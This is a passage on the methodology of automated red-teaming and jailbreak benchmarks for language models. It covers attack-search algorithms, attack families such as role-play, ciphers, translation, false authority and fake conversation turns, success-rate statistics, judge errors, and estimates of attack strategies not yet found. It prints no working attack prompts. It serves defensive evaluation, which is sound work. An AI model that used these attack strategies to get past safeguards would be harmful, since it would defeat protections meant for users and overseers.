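Computer scientists call this a quality-diversity algorithm. It keeps a mediocre translation attack even if role-play works much better, because it compares each attack only with others in the same cell. It can then use that attack to develop a stronger one. But people define the cells beforehand, so nothing directs the search toward attack styles that aren't on the grid. Even when the archive is full, the best prompt in a cell may still fail.

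Another approach is to reward novelty directly. The evaluator trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, with a reward such as

$$R(x) = \text{harm}(x) + \beta\,\bigl[1 - \max_{x' \in H}\text{sim}(x,x')\bigr],$$

where $\text{harm}(x)$ is the judge's score for the response to prompt $x$, $H$ is the set of earlier prompts, sim measures similarity between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how much novelty is worth. This needs no grid, but everything depends on the similarity measure. Damianakis and Psounis note that attackers have inflated such scores by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text at the start. Google DeepMind's 2026 system for testing Gemini 4 instead rewards new manipulation techniques and gives no credit for new wordings, although Google has not published its list of techniques.

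In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) constrained their automated search for attacks by discarding redundant prompts and requiring successes in a minimum share of threat categories. With equal query budgets on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the search found 47 confirmed failures, compared with 23 for an existing automated attack, 18 for templates and 12 for human experts. The categories were failures such as reward hacking and deliberate underperformance, so these ratios may differ for harmful requests.

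### Success, diversity and realism in Jailbreak-Zero

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, measured the trade-offs of searching for diverse or realistic attacks. They gave an attacking model, Gemma 3 27B, a description of one of 14 safety policies rather than a list of harmful requests, and had it write 20,000 prompts likely to elicit a violation. The target, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each prompt five times. A prompt counted as a success only if Llama Guard 3 marked all five answers as unsafe.

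They scored each set of prompts in four ways. The ASR is the share of prompts that succeeded, and a policy counts as covered if its ASR is above 10%. Diversity is the number of distinct topics in a sample of 1,000 successful prompts, which a program estimates by clustering their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Fidelity compares the prompts with real user messages. It uses perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, here one trained on real messages:

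$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\text{perplexity of real messages}}{\text{perplexity of attack prompts for policy }p}.$$

Hu and colleagues then trained the attacking model on pairs of prompts, teaching it to prefer one prompt in each pair. To increase success, they paired prompts that worked with prompts that didn't. To increase diversity, they thinned out near-duplicates among the successful prompts before training. To increase fidelity, they added pairs in which both prompts worked but one was more realistic.

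| Training of the attacking model | Policies covered, of 14 | Average ASR | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Success | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Success and diversity | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Success and fidelity | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| All three | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training for success alone made the prompts less varied and less realistic. Nearly doubling the number of topics lowered ASR by only about 4 points. Hu and colleagues describe the combined result as Pareto optimal, meaning that no objective could improve without another getting worse. The table shows only that it beats the untrained model on every measure, and a different method might do better.

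They suggest favouring coverage when looking for risks, diversity when collecting data for safety training, and fidelity when estimating how often a product will fail in real use. The developer's suite is mainly for finding weaknesses, so it can include prompts that few ordinary users would write.

The names "coverage" and "diversity" don't quite match what these measures capture. Coverage depends on the target model as well as the search, so a safer model would lower it even if the search tried the same attacks. Diversity counts topics rather than attack techniques, so one role-play template applied to 300 subjects could score very well while testing only one technique.

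### Technique coverage in AutoPI

AutoPI, the tool by Damianakis and Psounis, counts techniques directly, using a taxonomy that divides the 34 techniques into 132 sub-techniques. For each test scenario, AutoPI first tries a standard injection, then has a language model write one injection for every sub-technique. If they all fail, it rewrites each one up to three times, using a judge's diagnosis of what went wrong. It stops at the first success and makes at most 529 attempts per scenario. AutoPI can also skip the sub-techniques and just keep rewriting the standard injection.

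Damianakis and Psounis compared both strategies with other recent attackers on AgentDojo, a test with 949 scenarios, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The success rates are at roughly equal computing cost, while the technique counts come from longer runs for the rival attackers:

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques with a success, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
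| AutoPI, rewriting only | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 |

Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep, but over 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority. A developer who fixed that weakness might see the attacker's success rate fall sharply and still be exposed to the ten or so techniques that only the sweep had shown to work.

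The comparison is somewhat circular, because AutoPI writes its attacks from the same taxonomy that scores them. To address this, Damianakis and Psounis used three calls to a language model to label each successful injection, without revealing which attacker wrote it, and counted a technique if at least two calls agreed. They also compared equal numbers of successes, since an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique. With 98 successes each, the full sweep averaged 22.9 techniques and PIMiner 20.4, which reduced the sweep's lead from nine techniques to about 2.5. On a smaller test with 41 scenarios, PIMiner led instead, with 16.9 techniques to AutoPI's 8.8 at equal sample size, mainly because each PIMiner injection combines about five techniques.

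### Why paraphrases add little coverage

AutoPI's rewriting strategy reworded one attack, the standard injection, up to 600 times per scenario. All 20 techniques it used successfully had appeared by the 100th attempt. Later attempts broke more scenarios but added no new techniques.

The same thing would happen if the developer wrote four paraphrases of each of the 20 variants. The suite would grow from 8,000 prompts to 40,000 but still contain 20 ideas.

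Paraphrases are still useful, because one clumsy wording may fail where a better one would work. When AutoPI added rewrites to its sweep, the share of scenarios it broke rose from 24.4% to 42.9%, and the number of successful techniques rose from 26 to 31. Trying two or three wordings of each technique therefore tests it more fairly. After that, adding a new technique is probably more useful than writing another paraphrase.

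### Measuring diversity

The number of filled taxonomy cells is the easiest measure to interpret, and trivial edits can't inflate it. But it depends on the taxonomy. Dividing role-play into ten subtypes, for example, would make a role-play suite look diverse. The developer should also report how many prompts each cell contains and how many succeeded. These counts distinguish a technique that nobody tested from one that failed in, say, all 200 prompts, which is evidence of resistance.

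Average embedding distance requires no taxonomy, so it can reveal variety that the categories miss, but embeddings mostly capture subject matter. Two requests about different crimes in the same template may look far apart, while two quite different attacks on one request may look close. Damianakis and Psounis partly avoided this by masking the attacker's goal before computing the embeddings. The ranking still depended on the embedding model. Over all AgentDojo scenarios, PIMiner scored the same as AutoPI with one model and higher with another.

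Counting distinct successful strategies comes closest to what a developer needs to fix a model, but it works badly on robust models. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, each attacker in the AutoPI study broke four to six of the 97 scenarios. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI covered 25% to 400% more classes of technique than its rivals on this model, but the actual counts were five classes for AutoPI and four, two and one for the others. With so few successes, one more or one fewer could change the ranking.

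For the developer, the number of filled cells is the best main measure of coverage, with embedding distance as a check for near-copies within a cell. Comparisons between suites should use equal numbers of prompts.

### Removing duplicates and broken variants

Candidate prompts from several sources overlap heavily. Hu and colleagues counted a successful prompt as new only if its bigram similarity to every earlier one was below one third. Bigrams are pairs of adjacent words, so this test catches copied text but can miss paraphrases. They thinned out their training data by repeatedly finding the two prompts with the most similar embeddings and deleting one.

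The developer should apply these filters to the attack wording, not to the full prompt. The suite deliberately uses the same 400 requests in every variant, so a filter that compared full prompts might delete a translation attack because it contains the same request as a role-play attack. A person should review borderline pairs, since two prompts can share most of their words but differ in the one sentence that makes an attack work.

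The next check is whether each variant still asks for the harmful thing. Rewriting can soften a request, translation can lose its meaning, and encoding can garble it. Software can decode encoded prompts and compare them with the originals. For other variants, a reader who hasn't seen the original request can write down what the variant asks for, and a second person can compare that description with the original. AutoPI automatically discards injections that contain a placeholder where the attacker's goal should be.

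A variant can also be correct but unreadable to the model under test. Zhu and colleagues applied each jailbreak to multiple-choice science questions and measured how much accuracy fell. The developer can check readability in the same way, using harmless questions that the model normally gets right. If the model answers 90% of them correctly in plain English but 10% in a certain cipher, its refusals in that cipher are weak evidence of safety. The developer should keep the variant for future models but report its results separately.

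### Setting quotas and holding families back

Quotas stop the easiest source from filling the suite. For 20 variants, the developer might choose:

| Attack family | Variants |
|---|---|
| Role-play and fiction | 3 |
| False authority and other persuasion | 3 |
| Ciphers and other encodings | 3 |
| Translation | 3 |
| Gradual escalation over several turns | 3 |
| Completing a document or code | 2 |
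| Dictating the form of the answer | 2 |
| Combinations of families | 1 |

These numbers ensure only that the suite can detect a weakness to either role-play or translation. They don't reflect how often attackers use each one, so an estimate for real users would need weights from traffic data.

A test suite also needs to put a minimum amount of effort into each family of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use fake conversation turns. The general attacker could also use fake turns, but evidently didn't exploit them fully.

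Every request should appear in every variant, if the budget allows. Otherwise, one attack family may look effective only because it got milder requests. If 8,000 prompts are too many, the developer can randomly assign each request to five of the 20 variants, which makes 2,000 prompts and gives each variant about 100 requests.

The developer should also keep one or two whole families of attack out of both the suite and any safety training, to test later whether the model's resistance extends to new kinds of attack. Holding back random variants would not work as well, because a held-back role-play prompt would closely resemble others in the suite. Choosing the families at random prevents the developer from reserving ones the model already resists.

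### Suites tuned against one model

Suppose a red team has 200 candidate attacks, of which 20 work on model A, 20 work on model B, and 5 of these work on both. If the team develops its suite against model A and keeps only the attacks that succeed, model A will fail all 20 tests and model B will fail 5, although the two models are equally vulnerable to the full set of 200. A suite developed the same way against model B would reverse the ranking.

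The same bias affects comparisons between two versions of one model. If the developer collects attacks that beat the old version, trains the new version to refuse them, and tests both on that collection, the new version is almost certain to look safer. Some of the improvement may be real, but part of it comes from choosing prompts that the old version was known to fail on.

How much this matters depends on how well attacks transfer between models. Hu and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts for each of 200 harmful behaviours, used two small Llama models to pick the best 30 for each behaviour, and tested those on two larger models. At least one of the 30 worked for 99.5% of behaviours on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so prompts selected on one model can work very well on others. But with 30 tries per behaviour, these figures could hide large differences between models in how often each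 prompt works.

When comparing models, it is safer to write the test suite without feedback from any of them. Hu and colleagues did this when they sent the same unselected prompts to eight open models. The average attack success rate was about 20% to 21% for two Llama 3.1 models and 28% to 30% for two Qwen 2.5 and two Mistral models. The evaluator can instead tune the attacks on several models outside the comparison, or run a separate search against each compared model with the same budget. Separate searches are the most realistic option for a determined attacker, but the models then face different prompts, so the results can't be paired by prompt.

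### The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark

The AILuminate Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons, an industry association, follows many of these steps. In *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) sent 1,200 English prompts in 12 hazard categories to 39 open-weight text models. They then applied every attack tactic, including role-play, misdirection, encodings and translation, to every prompt and compared the results. They call the fall in the share of safe responses under attack the resilience gap.

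On average, 79.9% of responses were safe without an attack and 60.1% with one, a gap of 19.8 points. All 39 models did worse under attack, and 35 dropped by at least one of the benchmark's five grades. The gap was between 15 and 26 points in every hazard category except sexual content, where it was 6 points and far fewer responses were safe even without an attack.

Results varied far more between tactics than between hazards. The two strongest tactics had a large effect overall and the weakest had almost none, but every tactic except the weakest cut at least one model's safe rate by more than 30 points. In a smaller test with images, one tactic worked every time on one model and never on another. Because the score weights all tactics equally, adding weak tactics makes every model look more resilient. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend critically on the choice of tactics.

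These results also depend on the judge. On 921 responses with known labels, it missed 17.1% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. It flagged 39.9% of responses under attack, which the Rogan-Gladen correction reduces to a true unsafe rate of about 19%. The correction fails for the plain prompts, where the judge flagged only 20.1% of responses, less than its 29.7% false positive rate on the labelled set. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged safe responses less often on plain prompts than on the labelled set, which included the attacks. Some of the 19.8-point gap between attacked and plain prompts may come from the judge and not the models.

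For this reason, Maple and colleagues, who designed the next stage, decided not to publish results. Their version 0.7, from February 2026, contains only the taxonomy and method. They explain that a judge's average accuracy can hide blind spots for particular attacks, and they want future versions to measure the judge's reliability for each attack family. MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, but its website still lists the version 0.5 draft as its jailbreak benchmark.

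### Versions and updates

A suite becomes less useful as developers learn what is in it. MLCommons doesn't publish its attack prompts, mainly to prevent misuse, and this also makes it harder to train a model on them. At the developer in the example, though, the people who fix the model can see every failure. Once a prompt that the model failed is used in safety training, it can still show whether an old weakness has returned, but it is no longer fair evidence of how the model handles new attacks.

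Hu and colleagues compared an unchanged attacking model with one that was retrained as its target became safer. They trained a Llama model to refuse the attacks they had found, attacked it again, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the unchanged attacker's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 21.1% to 13.7%, and the number of topics covered by its successful attacks fell from 196 to 165. When they retrained the attacker on the updated target each time, its ASR fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, and the number of topics fell only from 321 to 306. A developer who never updated the attacks would have overestimated how much the safety training achieved.

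Updating the suite can also change the average ASR when the model stays the same. The new version of the model had an average ASR of 15% on the original 20 variants. If the developer adds five recent attacks that succeed 35% of the time, the average rises to 19%. To keep results comparable, the developer can keep the original 20 as a fixed core and report the five additions separately. When the core becomes outdated, the developer should run at least one older model on both the old and new suites to show how much of any change comes from the suite.

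Updates can follow a schedule, with an exception for urgent cases. Maple and colleagues add a new attack outside their normal literature search if the press or incident reports cover it widely, practitioners adopt it quickly, or an outside body shows interest in testing it. Each version of the suite needs a version number and a record of the exact prompts, the code and settings that produced them, the source and techniques of each variant, and the models that gave feedback during development. Later evaluators can use the list of models to tell which comparisons the suite might bias.

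## Summarising results across attack variants

The new version's 8,000 results, of which the judge flagged 1,200, form a table of 400 requests by 20 attack variants. Let $y_{iv}$ be 1 if variant $v$ succeeded on request $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $a_v$ be the ASR of variant $v$ over all $n$ requests. Evaluators usually reduce the table to one of three numbers:

$$\text{mean}=\sum_v w_v a_v, \qquad \text{best}=\max_v a_v, \qquad \text{union}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_v y_{iv},$$

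where the weights $w_v$ add up to 1. Suppose the results for the new version are:

| Summary | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | 15% | How often does a variant picked at random work? |
| Best single variant | 34% | How often does the strongest variant work on its own? |
| Union | 59% | On what share of requests does at least one variant work? |

The mean is never higher than the best, which is never higher than the union. Which one matters depends on the attacker. Someone who copies whatever jailbreak is circulating succeeds at roughly the mean rate, while someone who has found the strongest variant and uses it for every request succeeds at the best rate. The union is the success rate for someone who tries all 20 variants on every request and can tell when an answer is useful. It overstates the danger if the provider would block that person after a few attempts.

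### Weights behind the mean

Equal weights are still a choice, because they let the number of variants in each family decide how much the family counts. The developer could use weights from its logs instead:

| Attack family | Variants | Average ASR | Share of attacks in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play and fiction | 3 | 28% | 60% |
| False authority and other persuasion | 3 | 14% | 20% |
| Ciphers and other encodings | 3 | 4% | 0% |
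| Translation | 3 | 8% | 10% |
| Gradual escalation | 3 | 26% | 5% |
| Completing a document or code | 2 | 15% | 0% |
| Dictating the form of the answer | 2 | 10% | 5% |
| Combinations | 1 | 10% | 0% |

Weighting each family's ASR by its share in the logs gives an overall ASR of 22.2%, compared with 15% for equal weights. The same model would have an overall ASR of 11.7% on a suite that was 68% ciphers and 32% role-play.

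Weights from logs describe only the current mix of attacks. If the developer fixes the weakness to role-play, some users will move to gradual escalation, which works almost as often. The mix may also differ by topic, in which case the developer needs a weight for each combination of topic and attack family.

Published averages can hide as much variation. In results from the first full version of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, released in October 2026, eight open-weight models gave unsafe responses to 18.65% of attacked prompts, averaged over 11 attacks (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). The rate was 35.7% for role-play and template attacks, 32.8% for attacks that wrap the request in a structured format, and between 12.0% and 14.9% for four other categories. Depending on how the categories are weighted, the average could be anywhere from about 12% to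 36%. It also depends on what counts as an attack. When Nguyen and colleagues included plain requests in the average for their eight attacks, the ASR under keyword matching fell from 68.3% to 62.1%.

### The variant sensitivity measure and union coverage

Papers that introduce a jailbreak often report only its best setting. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that they should also report two other figures. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) compares the best ASR with the unweighted mean:

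$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best} - \text{mean}}{\text{best}}.$$

It is 0 if all variants work equally well and close to 1 if only one works. For the developer's suite it is 0.56. The second figure, union coverage, is the union defined above.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal calculated both for two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests, with the HarmBench classifier as judge. The first attack, PAIR, had nine configurations, which combined three instruction templates for the prompt-rewriting model with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. The second, bijection learning, teaches the target model a letter code through examples and then sends the request in that code. It had 36 configurations, which combined six levels of scrambling with six different numbers of examples.

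| Attack and target | Best | Mean | VSM | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The union exceeds the best configuration by 18 to 33 percentage points. Reporting only the 17% for Llama would omit another 26 of the 100 requests that other settings of the same attack broke.

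The VSM is harder to interpret because it depends on which settings the evaluator includes. On Mistral, six of the 36 bijection configurations had an average ASR of 66%, and the other 30 averaged 6%. The six used a code that left every letter unchanged, so the model was reading ordinary English. The VSM is 0.19 among these six and 0.80 across all 36. The target models were small and probably couldn't decode most of the real codes, so the 0.80 mainly reflects how many unusable settings were in the grid. An attacker would drop those settings after a few tries. Similarly, the one-round and two-round PAIR configurations are shorter runs of the same attack. If only the three-round configurations are included, the mean ASR on Mistral rises to 59.0% and the VSM falls from 0.43 to 0.14.

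Union coverage has a different problem because it mixes the effect of attack variety with the effect of extra attempts. Three PAIR templates with three rounds each can make nine attempts, while the best single template makes three. With three attempts in total, one template refined over three rounds succeeded on 69% of requests to Mistral, while three templates tried once each succeeded on 48%.

The unions are also close to what we would expect if the three templates had succeeded independently of each other. On Mistral, independence would have given a union of 49% after one round and 93% after three, and the actual figures were 48% and 88%. So the templates may not have been good at breaking different requests, and running the best template three times might have done as well. To show that variants complement each other, an evaluator should also run the best variant alone the same number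 of times.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal consider the objection that the best ASR is the right number to report because it shows what an attacker can do. They reply that an attacker can use more than one variant. That is a good reason to report the union alongside the best ASR, as long as the number of attempts is stated, but it does little to justify reporting the VSM. Listing the ASR for every variant is more informative than the VSM and no harder.

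### Luck in the best variant

If all 20 variants had the same true ASR of 15%, each rate measured on 400 requests would have a standard error of 1.8 points, and the highest of the 20 would be about 18% by chance. With 100 requests, the highest would be nearly 21%. Both figures assume a correlation of 0.3 between results for the same request. The highest measured rate tends to overstate that variant's true rate because the variant usually ranks first partly by chance. This bias, called the winner's curse, is largest when many variants have similar rates and smallest when one is far above the rest.

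Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the same bias in leaderboards of model ability. On each of 14 benchmarks, they picked the top model using half the tasks and rescored it on the other half. The error in the winning score averaged 2.4 points.

The developer can likewise choose the best variant on 200 requests and report its ASR on the other 200 or on fresh requests. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeat the split many times and average the results, so that every item is used in both steps. To get valid intervals, they weight each candidate in proportion to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is its score, instead of picking a single winner in each split. With $\tau = 1$, as in their main experiments, a variant with an ASR of 34% would get only 1.2 times the weight of one at 14%, and the result would be close to the plain mean. To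 approximate the best variant's ASR, the developer would need a much smaller $\tau$, such as 0.02.

Retesting also makes a large search practical. FAR.AI's leaderboard project started with 1,500 variants, and Timm and colleagues first tried each on eight requests per domain. They tested variants that succeeded on at least four with 24 new requests, then ran those that succeeded on at least half of the 24 on the full set of 72. A variant with a true ASR of 20% has about a 6% chance of passing the first stage, but almost no chance of passing the second as well. The full set included the 32 requests from the first two stages, so a little selection bias remains. Using only the other 40 would give a less biased estimate.

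The best variant for one model may not be the best for the next. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models from 25 collections of pretraining data and tested them with 91 attack templates. Among pairs of models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of examples in later training, 67% had the same best template. Among pairs from separate pretraining runs on the same data, 27% did. Some of the disagreement is noise, since each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, but noise affects both figures. The models had at most a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Still, a developer who pretrains a new model should search again for the best variant instead of retesting only the one that worked best on the previous model.

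### False alarms in the union

A judge's mistakes partly average out in the mean, but they accumulate in the union, because a single false alarm is enough to mark a request as broken. If the judge's false positive rate is $f$ and its errors are independent, the share of fully refused requests that it marks as broken after $V$ variants is

$$1-(1-f)^V.$$

A judge with a 2% false positive rate, scoring 20 variants of each request, would mark 33% of requests as broken even if the model refused every variant. If the developer's judge behaved this way and caught every request that was really broken, the true union would be about 39% instead of 59%.

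Errors are rarely independent, though. A judge that misclassifies a refusal as compliance because the request mentions bombs will probably do so again under other variants. If the same 2% of requests caused all the false alarms, the union would be at most 2 points too high. The usual judge correction can't determine how far off the union is, because it uses only average error rates and the union depends on how the errors cluster.

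Evaluators have tried two ways of adjusting for this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this made the attack that had looked strongest, which samples many versions of each prompt, look weakest. But the method overcorrects when a request has several flagged responses, because the attack succeeded if even one flag is right. If each flag has an independent 22% chance of being right, a request with ten flags has a 92% chance of being truly broken.

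*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) makes the second kind of calculation, using a precision estimate from 400 flagged responses that two people checked. In its results, rates based on many samples are often less affected by false alarms than single-response rates, because most successful runs contain several harmful responses. This is reassuring for requests with many flagged responses but offers little reassurance for requests with only one.

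The developer can check the union by hand. For each of the 236 requests counted as broken, a person reads the flagged responses until they find a harmful one. If most flags are right, this takes perhaps 300 readings instead of 1,200. Suppose 55 of the requests have only one flag, and 35 of those flags are false alarms. If the review confirms that the other 181 requests are broken, the union falls from 59% to 50%.

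### Could judge errors explain the published unions?

The HarmBench classifier's false positive rate varies widely with the responses it classifies. On the difficult set that Gao used, it was about 16%. At that rate, a test with 36 variants would count nearly every request as broken even if the model always refused. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), people checked 500 responses from a run of 4 million and found that 79% of the classifier's flags were correct. The classifier had flagged only about 11,200 responses, so its false positive rate was roughly 0.06%.

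The bijection learning results suggest a low false positive rate for most of the grid. On Llama, 24 of the 36 configurations had an ASR of 0%. None of their 2,400 responses was flagged, so by the rule of three the false positive rate for such responses is probably below 0.13%. On Mistral, 15 of the 36 configurations had an ASR of 0%. But many of the responses in the 0% configurations were probably refusals or nonsense, which are easy to judge, so they are weak evidence about the false positive rate in the other configurations.

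In the remaining 12 configurations on Llama, the classifier flagged 97 of 1,200 responses. If its false positive rate there was 2% and its errors were independent, it would wrongly mark about 22% of refused requests as broken, and the true union would be around 27% instead of 43%. At a false positive rate of 0.06%, the union would hardly change. The 43% therefore can't be relied on until someone reads the flagged responses.

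The 100% for Mistral is better supported. The six configurations with readable text had ASRs of 49% to 81% and together succeeded on 95 of the 100 requests, far more than a plausible rate of false alarms could explain. Only the other five requests depend entirely on weaker configurations. However, Mistral might have answered many of the requests without the attack, so it is unclear how much the attack itself contributed.

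A union, which counts a request as broken if any attack succeeds, would be almost meaningless for the new MLCommons benchmark because its judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in a human-labelled set. The rate must have been lower in the benchmark, where the judge flagged only 18.65% of all attacked responses. But even at a rate of 10%, with independent errors, the judge would wrongly mark 69% of the requests that a model refused under all 11 attacks as broken.

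### Intervals for the three summaries

The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole requests, works for both the mean and the union. For the mean, it gives roughly the 13% to 17% found earlier. Because the union is a proportion of requests, an evaluator can also use a Wilson interval for it, and can compare two versions' unions with a McNemar test. The Wilson interval for 236 of 400 is 54% to 64%. Llama's union of 43 in 100 has an interval of 34% to 53%, which doesn't account for judge errors.

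The software should not resample the variants in the same way. Drawing 20 variants with replacement gives only about 13 different ones on average, so the resampled unions would be too low.

The best variant needs more care. Xu and colleagues explain that the ordinary bootstrap can fail for a maximum when several candidates are nearly tied, because small changes in the sample switch the winner. They draw smaller resamples, of $m$ items from $N$, and estimate the bias as

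$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}} \times \text{average of (winner's score in the resample} - \text{its score in the full data)}.$$

With their setting of $m = N^{0.9}$, the developer would draw 219 requests at a time and subtract the estimated bias from 34%. In simulations based on a coding benchmark, this cut the average bias from 1.4 points to 0.2. Splitting the requests is simpler. If the variant chosen on one half succeeds on 66 of the other 200 requests, the ordinary Wilson interval of 27% to 40% is valid without a correction for selection, though it is wider than an interval from all 400 requests.

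### How the union grows with more variants

Adding a variant can raise the union but never lower it. A union of 59% is therefore hard to interpret without the attack budget, which here is 20 variants with one response each. If the developer tested the next version of the model with 25 variants, the union could be higher even if that version were slightly safer.

A curve of the union against the number of variants makes such comparisons possible. If $s_i$ of the $V$ variants broke request $i$, the average union over all possible choices of $k$ variants is

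$$U(k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left[1-\binom{V-s_i}{k}\bigg/\binom{V}{k}\right].$$

The fraction is the chance that none of the $k$ chosen variants is one that broke the request. At $k=1$ the formula gives the equally weighted mean, and at $k=V$ it gives the full union. For the new version, the curve might be:

| Variants tried | Average union |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 49% |
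| 20 | 59% |

To compare a suite of 25 variants with this one, the developer can read both curves at 20 variants, provided that both suites contain a similar mix of families. If a curve flattens early, the later variants mostly break requests that others have already broken, as paraphrases of one attack would. Here the curve is still rising slowly at 20 variants, by about 0.7 points per variant, though false alarms would also keep it rising.

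Maple, Kumar and Tapwal instead draw a curve that starts with the best configuration and repeatedly adds whichever one breaks the most new requests. It shows how few configurations an attacker would need with perfect hindsight. The curve always flattens because the most useful configurations come first, so a flat end is not evidence that the suite is nearly complete. They also choose the order using the same results they plot, which makes the early part of the curve too high, just as picking the best variant after seeing the results makes its score too high. Choosing the order on half of the requests and drawing the curve from the other half removes that bias.

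## Estimating which attacks the suite has missed

The union curve was still rising after all 20 of the developer's variants, so more variants of the same kinds would probably break more requests. The curve gives no information about attacks that use ideas missing from the suite. To learn about those, the developer can use the attacks people have already found to estimate how common the missing ones are, build a defence without using certain attack families and then test it on those families, or have someone try to break this defence. The estimate takes very little work but requires the strongest assumptions. Trying to break the defence requires the fewest, but if the attempt fails, other attackers might still succeed.

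### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose outside testers attack the new version with whatever methods they like until they have 500 successful attacks. People confirm each success, and reviewers sort the attacks into 60 strategies. Fifteen strategies appear once and ten appear twice. The developer wants to know the probability that the next success will use a strategy outside the 60. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

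The observed frequency of strategies outside the 60 is zero, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a new one is. The Good-Turing estimate instead uses the 15 strategies that appeared only once. If one of the 500 successes is removed at random, there is a 15/500 chance that it was the only example of its strategy, and that strategy would be new to someone who had seen only the other 499. The next success should therefore use a new strategy with a probability of about 3%.

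The algebra is short. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a success uses strategy $i$. After $n$ independent successes, strategy $i$ is still missing with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected missing mass is

$$\mathbb{E}[M_n] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

Strategy $i$ appears exactly once with probability $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. If $f_1$ is the number of strategies that appear once, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} = \mathbb{E}[M_{n-1}].$$

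On average, $f_1/n$ therefore equals the missing mass one draw earlier. It overstates the current missing mass by at most $1/n$ on average. The evaluator can compute it without knowing the strategies' probabilities or how many strategies exist.

Alan Turing devised the estimator while working on the Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, recount that Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good forgot the details. They also compare several confidence intervals. The one that suits this example is

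$$\frac{f_1}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}}{n},$$

where $f_2$ is the number of strategies that appear twice. It runs from 0.7% to 5.3%. Like the Wald interval, it shrinks to a single point at zero if no strategy appears once or twice. In that case they use an interval based on the Poisson distribution, which would have an upper limit of 0.74% for 500 successes.

Those intervals rely on large-sample approximations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), in a proof about rare facts, uses a guarantee that holds for any set of probabilities. That guarantee is far too loose here, because for 500 successes it allows an error of about 23 percentage points either way.

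The rule of three can't replace these methods because it applies only to a strategy that the developer names in advance. If that strategy never appears in 500 successes, its share is probably below 0.6%. The missing mass is the combined share of all absent strategies, including ones nobody has thought of.

### Chao's lower bound on the number of strategies

A 3% missing mass could consist of one strategy or thousands. Anne Chao's estimator gives a lower bound on the number. Let $f_0$ be the number of strategies that have not appeared. The expected counts are

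$$\mathbb{E}[f_0]=\sum_i(1-p_i)^n, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f_2]=\binom{n}{2}\sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)^{n-2},$$

along with the formula for $\mathbb{E}[f_1]$ above. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\left[\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}\right]^2 \le \sum_i(1-p_i)^n \,\sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)^{n-2}.$$

Substituting the expected counts and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f_0] \ge \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]^2}{2\,\mathbb{E}[f_2]}.$$

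The developer replaces the expected values with the observed counts. The result is $0.998 \times 15^2/20$, or about 11 missing strategies, so the estimated total is at least 71. This lower bound is itself an estimate and has sampling error. If seven strategies rather than ten had appeared twice, the bound would be 76.

The bound is close to the true number when the rare strategies are about equally common. If 11 missing strategies share the 3% equally, each accounts for roughly one success in 370. If there are also hundreds of much rarer strategies, 500 successes give almost no information about how many there are.

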